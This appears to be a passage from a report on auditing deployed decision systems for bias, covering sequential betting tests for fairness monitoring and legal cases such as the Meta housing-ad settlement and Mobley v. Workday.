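A yearly audit can miss a disparity for months. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, warns that fairness can worsen after deployment while a model's average performance looks stable, so tracking overall performance is no substitute for comparing groups. Continuous monitoring makes that comparison as each decision comes in.

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for repeated checks on a deployed system, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests a fair tool at the 5% level ten times as the data accumulate has about a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If the auditor keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is almost certain.

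Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with a sequential test, which stays valid however often the auditor looks. It works like a series of bets against the tool:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of €1.
2. Before seeing the results of the next man and woman, the auditor picks a number λ between −0.5 and 0.5, using only earlier results. A positive λ is a bet that the tool favours men.
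3. The auditor multiplies the stake by 1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result), where a result is 1 for advancing and 0 for rejection.
4. If the stake reaches €20, the auditor concludes that the tool treats the groups differently. Otherwise the betting continues.

If both groups have the same selection rate, wins and losses balance on average, so the expected stake stays at €1 whatever the auditor bets. A theorem called Ville's inequality implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. The auditor can therefore check after every decision and stop at any time, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

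Suppose the true selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, and the auditor uses λ = 0.2. In 30% of pairs only the man advances and the stake grows by a fifth. In 20% only the woman advances and it shrinks by a fifth. In the other half the stake doesn't change. In the long run the stake grows by about 1% per pair, so it reaches €20 after around 300 pairs. For these rates, 0.2 is the best possible λ. A real auditor has to learn the best λ from the data, so reaching €20 takes longer.

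Chugg and colleagues also tested what happens when a model changes. In one experiment on census data, a fair model made the first 400 decisions, then an unfair one took over. The betting test detected the change and kept false alarms within its limit. Repeated ordinary tests did not do both, even when corrected for the number of times the data were checked. The betting test can still miss a gap that opens and closes again quickly.

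Small gaps remain hard to detect because halving the gap roughly quadruples the data needed. Detection is even harder if a regulator tolerates small gaps, because the test then has to detect the excess over the limit. If the limit is 5 points, detecting a true gap of 6 points takes at least a hundred times as long as detecting one of 15, since the excess is 1 point instead of 10.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured this difficulty in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, using a different sequential test, which can also clear a model. They allowed a gap of 5 points and at most 4,000 queries, and ran each audit 20 times on models that predict income.

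| What the audit compared | True gap | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 17.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| Selection rates | 9.2 points | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| True positive rates | 0.9 points | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1,257 |
| True positive rates | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |

In the last row, an ordinary test that used all 3,362 available cases was right every time, though it lacks the betting method's exact guarantee against false alarms. Stopping early saves much work when the gap is large, but near the limit the auditor may do better to collect a large sample of fixed size.

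Measures that depend on outcomes add another delay, whereas monitoring of selection rates can start immediately. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed the COMPAS data in chronological order to simulate live monitoring, and the monitor produced no result for the first two years.

### What deployers would have to do, and who would pay

A monitor can only use what the deployer records. For a hiring tool, the deployer needs to record each applicant's group, the tool's recommendation, the version and cut-off, any filters, and what staff did with the recommendation. Barcelona Activa lacked several of these. Before monitoring begins, the deployer also has to choose a fairness measure and the largest gap between groups it will tolerate. It must also decide who investigates an alarm.

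Pooling the whole company's data into one bet can hide opposite disparities in different jobs, so the deployer could run a separate bet for each type of job and each stage. According to *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), the results of such tests can be averaged without further correction. If the average stake reached €20, at least one job or stage would probably have a gap, and the deployer could look for it in the separate results.

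Betting tests may require storing less data about sensitive traits than a yearly audit. The auditor needs to keep only the stake and a few running totals to continue the test, so the deployer could in principle delete each person's race soon after using it, though nobody could then repeat the calculation. *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) describes a related test that adds noise to protect individuals. In its experiments on monitoring a model's errors, the noise hardly delayed detection.

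The arithmetic costs almost nothing, so most of the expense would be staff time for keeping records and investigating alarms. Galdón-Clavell would make deployers responsible for ongoing monitoring, with outside evaluators supplying some of the tools and analysis, so deployers would presumably pay. The AI Act instead gives the main monitoring duty to providers, although deployers hold most of the data.

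A large employer could afford this, but a small one would learn little for the money. With 50 men and 50 women applying each year, even the ideal bet in the example above would take about six years to detect a 10-point gap. For small employers, it makes more sense for the provider to monitor similar jobs across all its customers and include the cost in the licence fee. The provider would then be judging its own product, so an outside auditor would still need access to the underlying records.

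## How have courts and regulators established bias in deployed systems?

The company that runs a system often holds the only records that could prove the system is biased, and it seldom hands them over willingly. Courts and regulators have tried several ways to overcome this problem since 2022. Under a settlement over housing advertisements on Facebook, an outside reviewer kept measuring the live system after the case ended. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known lawsuit about hiring software, the court has not yet addressed whether the software is biased after almost four years.

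### Facebook's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses which users may see an advertisement. Facebook's algorithms then predict which of those users are most likely to respond and show the advertisement mainly to them. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged in June 2022 that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. If so, a landlord could make an advertisement available to everyone in a city and still reach a mostly White audience.

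The housing department, HUD, had opened the case in 2018 and investigated it before the Justice Department took over. Meta, which owns Facebook, settled as soon as the Justice Department sued, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The company paid $115,054, which was the maximum civil penalty under the Act at the time but a trivial sum for Meta. It also stopped using a tool that found new audiences for housing advertisements, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

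**Variance** is the gap between two audiences. The eligible audience consists of the users who could have seen an advertisement given the advertiser's choices, and the actual audience consists of those to whom Facebook showed it. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of the actual one, the variance for sex is 8 percentage points. The system works while the advertisement is running:

1. It counts the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen the advertisement so far, in total rather than person by person.
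2. It compares these totals with the eligible audience.
3. It raises or lowers the advertisement's chance of winning a place on particular users' screens, so that the two audiences become more alike.
4. It repeats the comparison as more people see the advertisement.

Facebook does not ask users their race, so Meta estimates it from surnames and locations, with the same kind of method the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used for lenders.

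In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on numerical targets that became stricter in stages. The department announced that, by the end of that year, Meta had to reduce the variance to 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of the advertisements concerned, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0%.

These targets can allow large disparities. Suppose men and women are equally numerous in the eligible audience, and the actual audience is 60% men and 40% women. The variance is 10 points, which meets the target, but a woman was only two-thirds as likely as a man to see the advertisement. In a bias audit, that would be an impact ratio of 0.67. Similarly, a group that makes up 10% of the eligible audience could be missing entirely from the actual audience without the variance exceeding 10 points. One advantage of the agreement over many bias audits is that the target applies to each advertisement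 separately, so a skew towards men in one cannot cancel out a skew towards women in another.

### Checking Meta's figures

The settlement also provided for an independent reviewer to check every compliance report that Meta submitted. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse and the Justice Department consented, according to Guidehouse's reports. Guidehouse first examined how Meta calculated the figures and then verified the results for the period.

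For the first period, Guidehouse itself calculated the variance of each housing advertisement, once for sex and once for estimated race. It had also used synthetic data to test how much the results depended on the random noise Meta adds to protect users' privacy and on the probability threshold at which Meta assigns a user to a racial group. The threshold can change a measured disparity considerably, as it did in the tests on mortgage data.

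Guidehouse issued its first report in June 2023 and four more at roughly four-month intervals, and reported that Meta was meeting the targets. Few other systems have been checked so thoroughly. Guidehouse measured actual deliveries, over several periods, against limits that Meta could not change on its own. But it was hired to verify the agreed measure, and verification would not reveal the measure's weaknesses.

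In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Korolova and colleagues (2025) tested the system by buying advertisements as any customer could. They found that it reduces variance but raises the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reaches fewer people. They also point out that the settlement counts how often Facebook shows an advertisement, not how many different people see it. Meta could therefore improve its figures by showing the same advertisement repeatedly to the same few women, or by showing it to fewer men.

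Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has a court-supervised duty to meet the targets. The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest report there is a revised version of the fifth, from December 2024. The page therefore has no figures for the final eighteen months of scheduled oversight. Meta may still be running the system, but an outsider would have to repeat the researchers' experiment to find out how well it works.

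### Job advertisements in the Netherlands

The settlement covered housing advertisements in the United States. In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness investigated how Facebook distributes job advertisements, without help from Meta. It placed advertisements for real vacancies without restricting them by sex, then checked the audience figures that Facebook gives every advertiser. In the Netherlands, Facebook showed advertisements for jobs such as receptionist overwhelmingly to women.

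Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann took these figures to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which decides discrimination complaints. Under EU law, they only had to establish facts that suggested discrimination, and Meta then had to show that there was none. In February 2025 the Institute concluded that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users, because Meta had not refuted the presumption of discrimination. The complainants did not have to explain how the algorithm worked.

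The experiment was small, and an advertiser's dashboard does not show the make-up of the eligible audience. But Facebook has roughly equal numbers of men and women, so a nearly all-female audience is hard to attribute to chance. A gap of 5 points would have been much harder to establish this way, because the campaigners would have needed many more advertisements and reliable data on who could have seen them.

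The American case produced a remedy with figures but no finding, while the Dutch case produced a finding without such a remedy. The Institute's decisions are not binding, it cannot impose fines, and it did not appoint anyone to measure whether Meta changed the algorithm. A claimant could still use the decision in a Dutch court, which would have to take it seriously but need not follow it.

### A lender that had not tested its model

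State attorneys general in the US can demand documents before they sue, so they don't have to infer bias from outside experiments. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. One allegation was that a variable in Earnest's model, the average loan default rate at the college an applicant had attended, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused a loan or offered worse terms.

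A college's default rate describes other people who went there, and it can act as a proxy for race where colleges differ in their racial make-up, even though it seems relevant to a lender. The attorney general also objected to a rule that had automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, and alleged that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

These remain allegations, because the case ended in a settlement and no court examined the evidence. Earnest agreed to set up governance for its models, test them for unfair results, and report to the attorney general on its compliance. The state can therefore check whether Earnest is complying, but there are no public reports comparable to Guidehouse's.

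The settlement came three months after the federal government turned against disparate impact, and it rested partly on state consumer protection law. It treated the failure to test for bias as a fault in itself, whereas most rules on bias don't require companies to test.

### Explanations and trade secrets

A European who suspects a scoring system of bias can also start with her own data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment indicated that the customer might not be able to pay. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, to explain it, but Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. According to the Austrian court that heard the dispute, the information Dun & Bradstreet did provide suggested that the customer's credit was good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

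The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR gives the customer a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must now give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. A member state cannot exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did. A company therefore cannot rely on trade secrecy alone, a common reason for refusing auditors access, at least when the person asking is the subject of an automated decision.

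The ruling is less useful for proving discrimination against a group. An applicant could learn that a two-year gap in employment lowered her score, but not how many other women lost points for the same reason. A consumer organisation could collect hundreds of such explanations and look for a pattern, but the people who volunteered them would probably not be typical. The court did not give anyone a right to see selection rates.

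### Suing the provider of hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through the hiring platform of the software company Workday, and that every employer rejected him. He had no explanation for the rejections and no data when he filed *Mobley v. Workday* in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

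Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. The statutes Mobley relied on cover employers and their agents, so his case depended on whether Workday was either. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a provider can be liable as an agent if employers delegate part of the hiring decision to its tools, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. Her reasoning depended on the claim that the software recommends some candidates and rejects others, and would not extend to a tool that mechanically applied the employer's own criteria. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday is an employment agency.

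At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they make the legal claim plausible. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, the court found it plausible that software had rejected Mobley for a reason other than his qualifications. It relied on the number and variety of the rejections, the fact that some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application, and the allegation that Workday trained its tools on biased data.

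The rejections would be weak evidence at a trial. If every application has a 3% chance of success (an invented figure), about one in twenty people who send 100 applications will be rejected every time. Workday's platform handles enough applications that many people must have had such a run of rejections by chance. Proving disparate impact requires figures on how the tools treated different groups.

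### From one applicant to a collective

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what the plaintiffs will eventually have to prove: a significant disparate impact on people over forty, the specific practice responsible, and a causal link between the two. At this stage they only had to make substantial allegations that Workday's recommendations affected them all in a similar way. The order's only effect was that the court would notify people who might want to join.

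Finding those people was difficult, because a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the employer had switched on the AI features. The plaintiffs proposed letting applicants pick employers from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday objected that disclosing the list would harm its business and its customers. According to HR Dive, Workday then had to give an outside administrator a list of employers that had enabled the AI features, to check who was eligible. Proskauer quotes Workday's own figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period concerned, which might mean hundreds of millions of people, but just over 15,000 have joined.

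Workday has since lost several legal arguments. In March 2026, Lin ruled that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere disagree, so the question could reach the Supreme Court. In June, she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, she refused Workday's request to appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

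The plaintiffs have asked the court to certify class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. A hearing is set for March 2027, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the request and also asked the court to break up the existing age collective.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
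|---|---|
| Can a provider be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, if employers delegate hiring functions to its tools |
| Did employers delegate such functions to Workday? | Alleged; Workday denies it |
| Can job applicants bring disparate impact claims over age? | Yes, in this court |
| Can the applicants sue as a group? | Provisionally for age; undecided for the proposed classes |
| Did Workday's AI score the people who joined? | Workday says there is no evidence that it did |
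| Do the tools disadvantage any protected group? | Alleged; no finding |

The dispute over the group resembles the problem with pooling data from different jobs. In 2025 Lin reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a single question, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. Workday replies that there is no single system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them on different data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them.

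Workday's argument is self-interested but serious, because pooled figures can mislead. The plaintiffs could answer it by comparing applicants for the same job, if they can get the records. If the court makes everyone sue separately, hardly anyone will be able to afford the statisticians.

### The records nobody will hand over

In a federal lawsuit, each side can require the other to produce relevant evidence, a process called discovery. Mobley's lawyers asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data. A magistrate judge refused both requests in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

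A party only has to produce data it controls, and the judge found that Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand, even though the data are on Workday's systems and its contracts let it disclose them under a court order. CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes this result almost entirely to the contracts, under which customers own the data and keep them in separate storage. The plaintiffs had also sent demands to some of the customers, several of which told them to ask Workday, and the judge encouraged everyone to cooperate.

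Workday had to produce the federal reports on its own workforce because it uses the same tools to hire its staff. These reports could show whether the company had reason to suspect a problem. However, the standard report records employees' race and sex but not their age, so it cannot help with the age claim, the only one brought as a collective action. The most useful evidence still to come would be records from individual employers that used the features, showing each applicant's age, result and job.

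The complaint also alleges that Workday's platform connects to pymetrics, which provides screening games. Workday told the court that this connection only gives employers access to other companies' products. The study of pymetrics records, which found racial disparities in many individual positions, is therefore not evidence about the features now in dispute, but it does show that such disparities can be detected with the right records.

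In another Californian case, applicants are trying to overcome the lack of records by suing Eightfold AI under consumer-reporting laws, which give people rights to see and correct the information a reporting agency holds on them. They allege that Eightfold gathered information about them from unverified outside sources and ranked them without their knowledge. If they win, applicants could see their scores without first having to show that the scores are biased.

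### Does testing protect a company or expose it?

Workday's bias tests stayed secret under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that test code is an engineer's work rather than a communication with a lawyer. The magistrate judge accepted Workday's account that its lawyers had chosen the data, that the tests were done to obtain legal advice, and that the company had never sent the results to a regulator. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, she relied on an earlier ruling that raw data were not privileged but a lawyer's choices about selecting and analysing them were. Judge Lin upheld the decision in June.

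Workday had told customers in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias. The plaintiffs argued that a company cannot advertise its tests and then conceal them. The judge held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit, but would have done so if it had told the court that the tests showed its tools were fair. Houston Harbaugh, which advises defendants, therefore tells companies to use a test's conclusions in their defence only if they are prepared to produce the data.

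This gives a company a reason to test, since it can learn about a problem without creating evidence for its opponents. Others benefit only if the company acts on what it finds. A provider that privately finds a low impact ratio may do nothing, or it may repair the model, which helps applicants even though they never hear of it.

The ruling also gives companies a reason to separate tests done for legal advice from those done to satisfy New York City's law or as routine business checks, which are unlikely to be privileged. Houston Harbaugh recommends this separation. A company could run the private test first and commission the public audit only for tools that did well. Even if each published figure were accurate, the figures as a whole would then make the tools in use look better than they are.

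California's employment regulations have the opposite effect because they let a court take an employer's testing into account. An employer that wants credit for a test has to disclose it, and will do so only if the results are good or it responded well to bad ones. If an employer discloses no test, a judge may reasonably wonder whether it ran one.

Not testing also carries risks. Massachusetts counted a failure to test against Earnest, and an employer that does not know its tool's results cannot correct them before a plaintiff's expert calculates them. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Heather Bussing concedes that a company that looks for problems may find some, but advises it to look anyway, with a lawyer's help if it is worried. This is sound advice for a company that intends to act on the results, but one that would not change its tool regardless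 has much less to gain from testing, and the law gives it little reason to test.

American credit law offers a possible compromise, under which a lender's test of its own compliance can be privileged if the lender takes appropriate corrective action when the test reveals a probable violation. But the privilege only covers tests that generate new information, such as those using people who pose as borrowers. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is the kind of analysis most bias audits use. Lawmakers could extend the privilege to bias audits, so that a company could keep its results confidential only if it fixed the problems it found. Someone would still have to verify the fix, and people harmed by the earlier version of the system would lose evidence they might have used.

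### Lawsuits and routine audits compared

A court can order a company to produce documents and make its engineers testify under oath, whereas an auditor under New York's law gets only what the client provides. This advantage has been smaller in practice. After more than three years of litigation, Mobley's lawyers had neither the bias tests nor the applicant records, while New York employers publish at least some selection rates every year. Public authorities have had more success than private plaintiffs. The Justice Department could make access for an outside reviewer a condition of settling, and an attorney general can demand records before filing a case.

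Private cases also depend heavily on the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360 reports that in January 2026 Lin criticised Mobley's lawyers, saying the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel". The EEOC, the federal agency that might have taken over, has reversed its position on the underlying theory. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency supported Mobley in 2024, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted.

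Lawsuits take so long that the software they concern can change before they end. Four years will have passed between Mobley's first complaint and the hearing on class certification, and a trial would come later. Workday acquired two of the three disputed features only in 2024, when the case was a year old. In the Facebook case, Meta's deadline for meeting the December 2023 targets came more than five years after HUD's complaint. A yearly audit, by contrast, is at most a year out of date if the employer commissions it on time and uses recent data.

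Which systems get checked for bias depends on what triggers the check. A lawsuit starts only if someone suspects discrimination, and Mobley suspected it only after a very large number of rejections. Most applicants would assume their résumés were the problem. The main advantage of a routine audit is that it doesn't depend on suspicion, but New York's rule reaches only the tools that employers admit are covered. A successful case against a provider could affect far more people at once, because a single change to a default setting could alter decisions at thousands of employers. Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software.

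The threat of a lawsuit probably deters companies more than New York's fines do, although nobody has measured either effect. A class action over millions of applications could cost a provider far more than fines of $1,500 a day. But the threat is uncertain and distant, and companies can reduce it by making their tools fairer or by rewriting contracts and putting their lawyers in charge of testing. Employers can easily ignore an audit requirement with small fines, but those that comply have to produce a figure that their lawyers cannot keep private.
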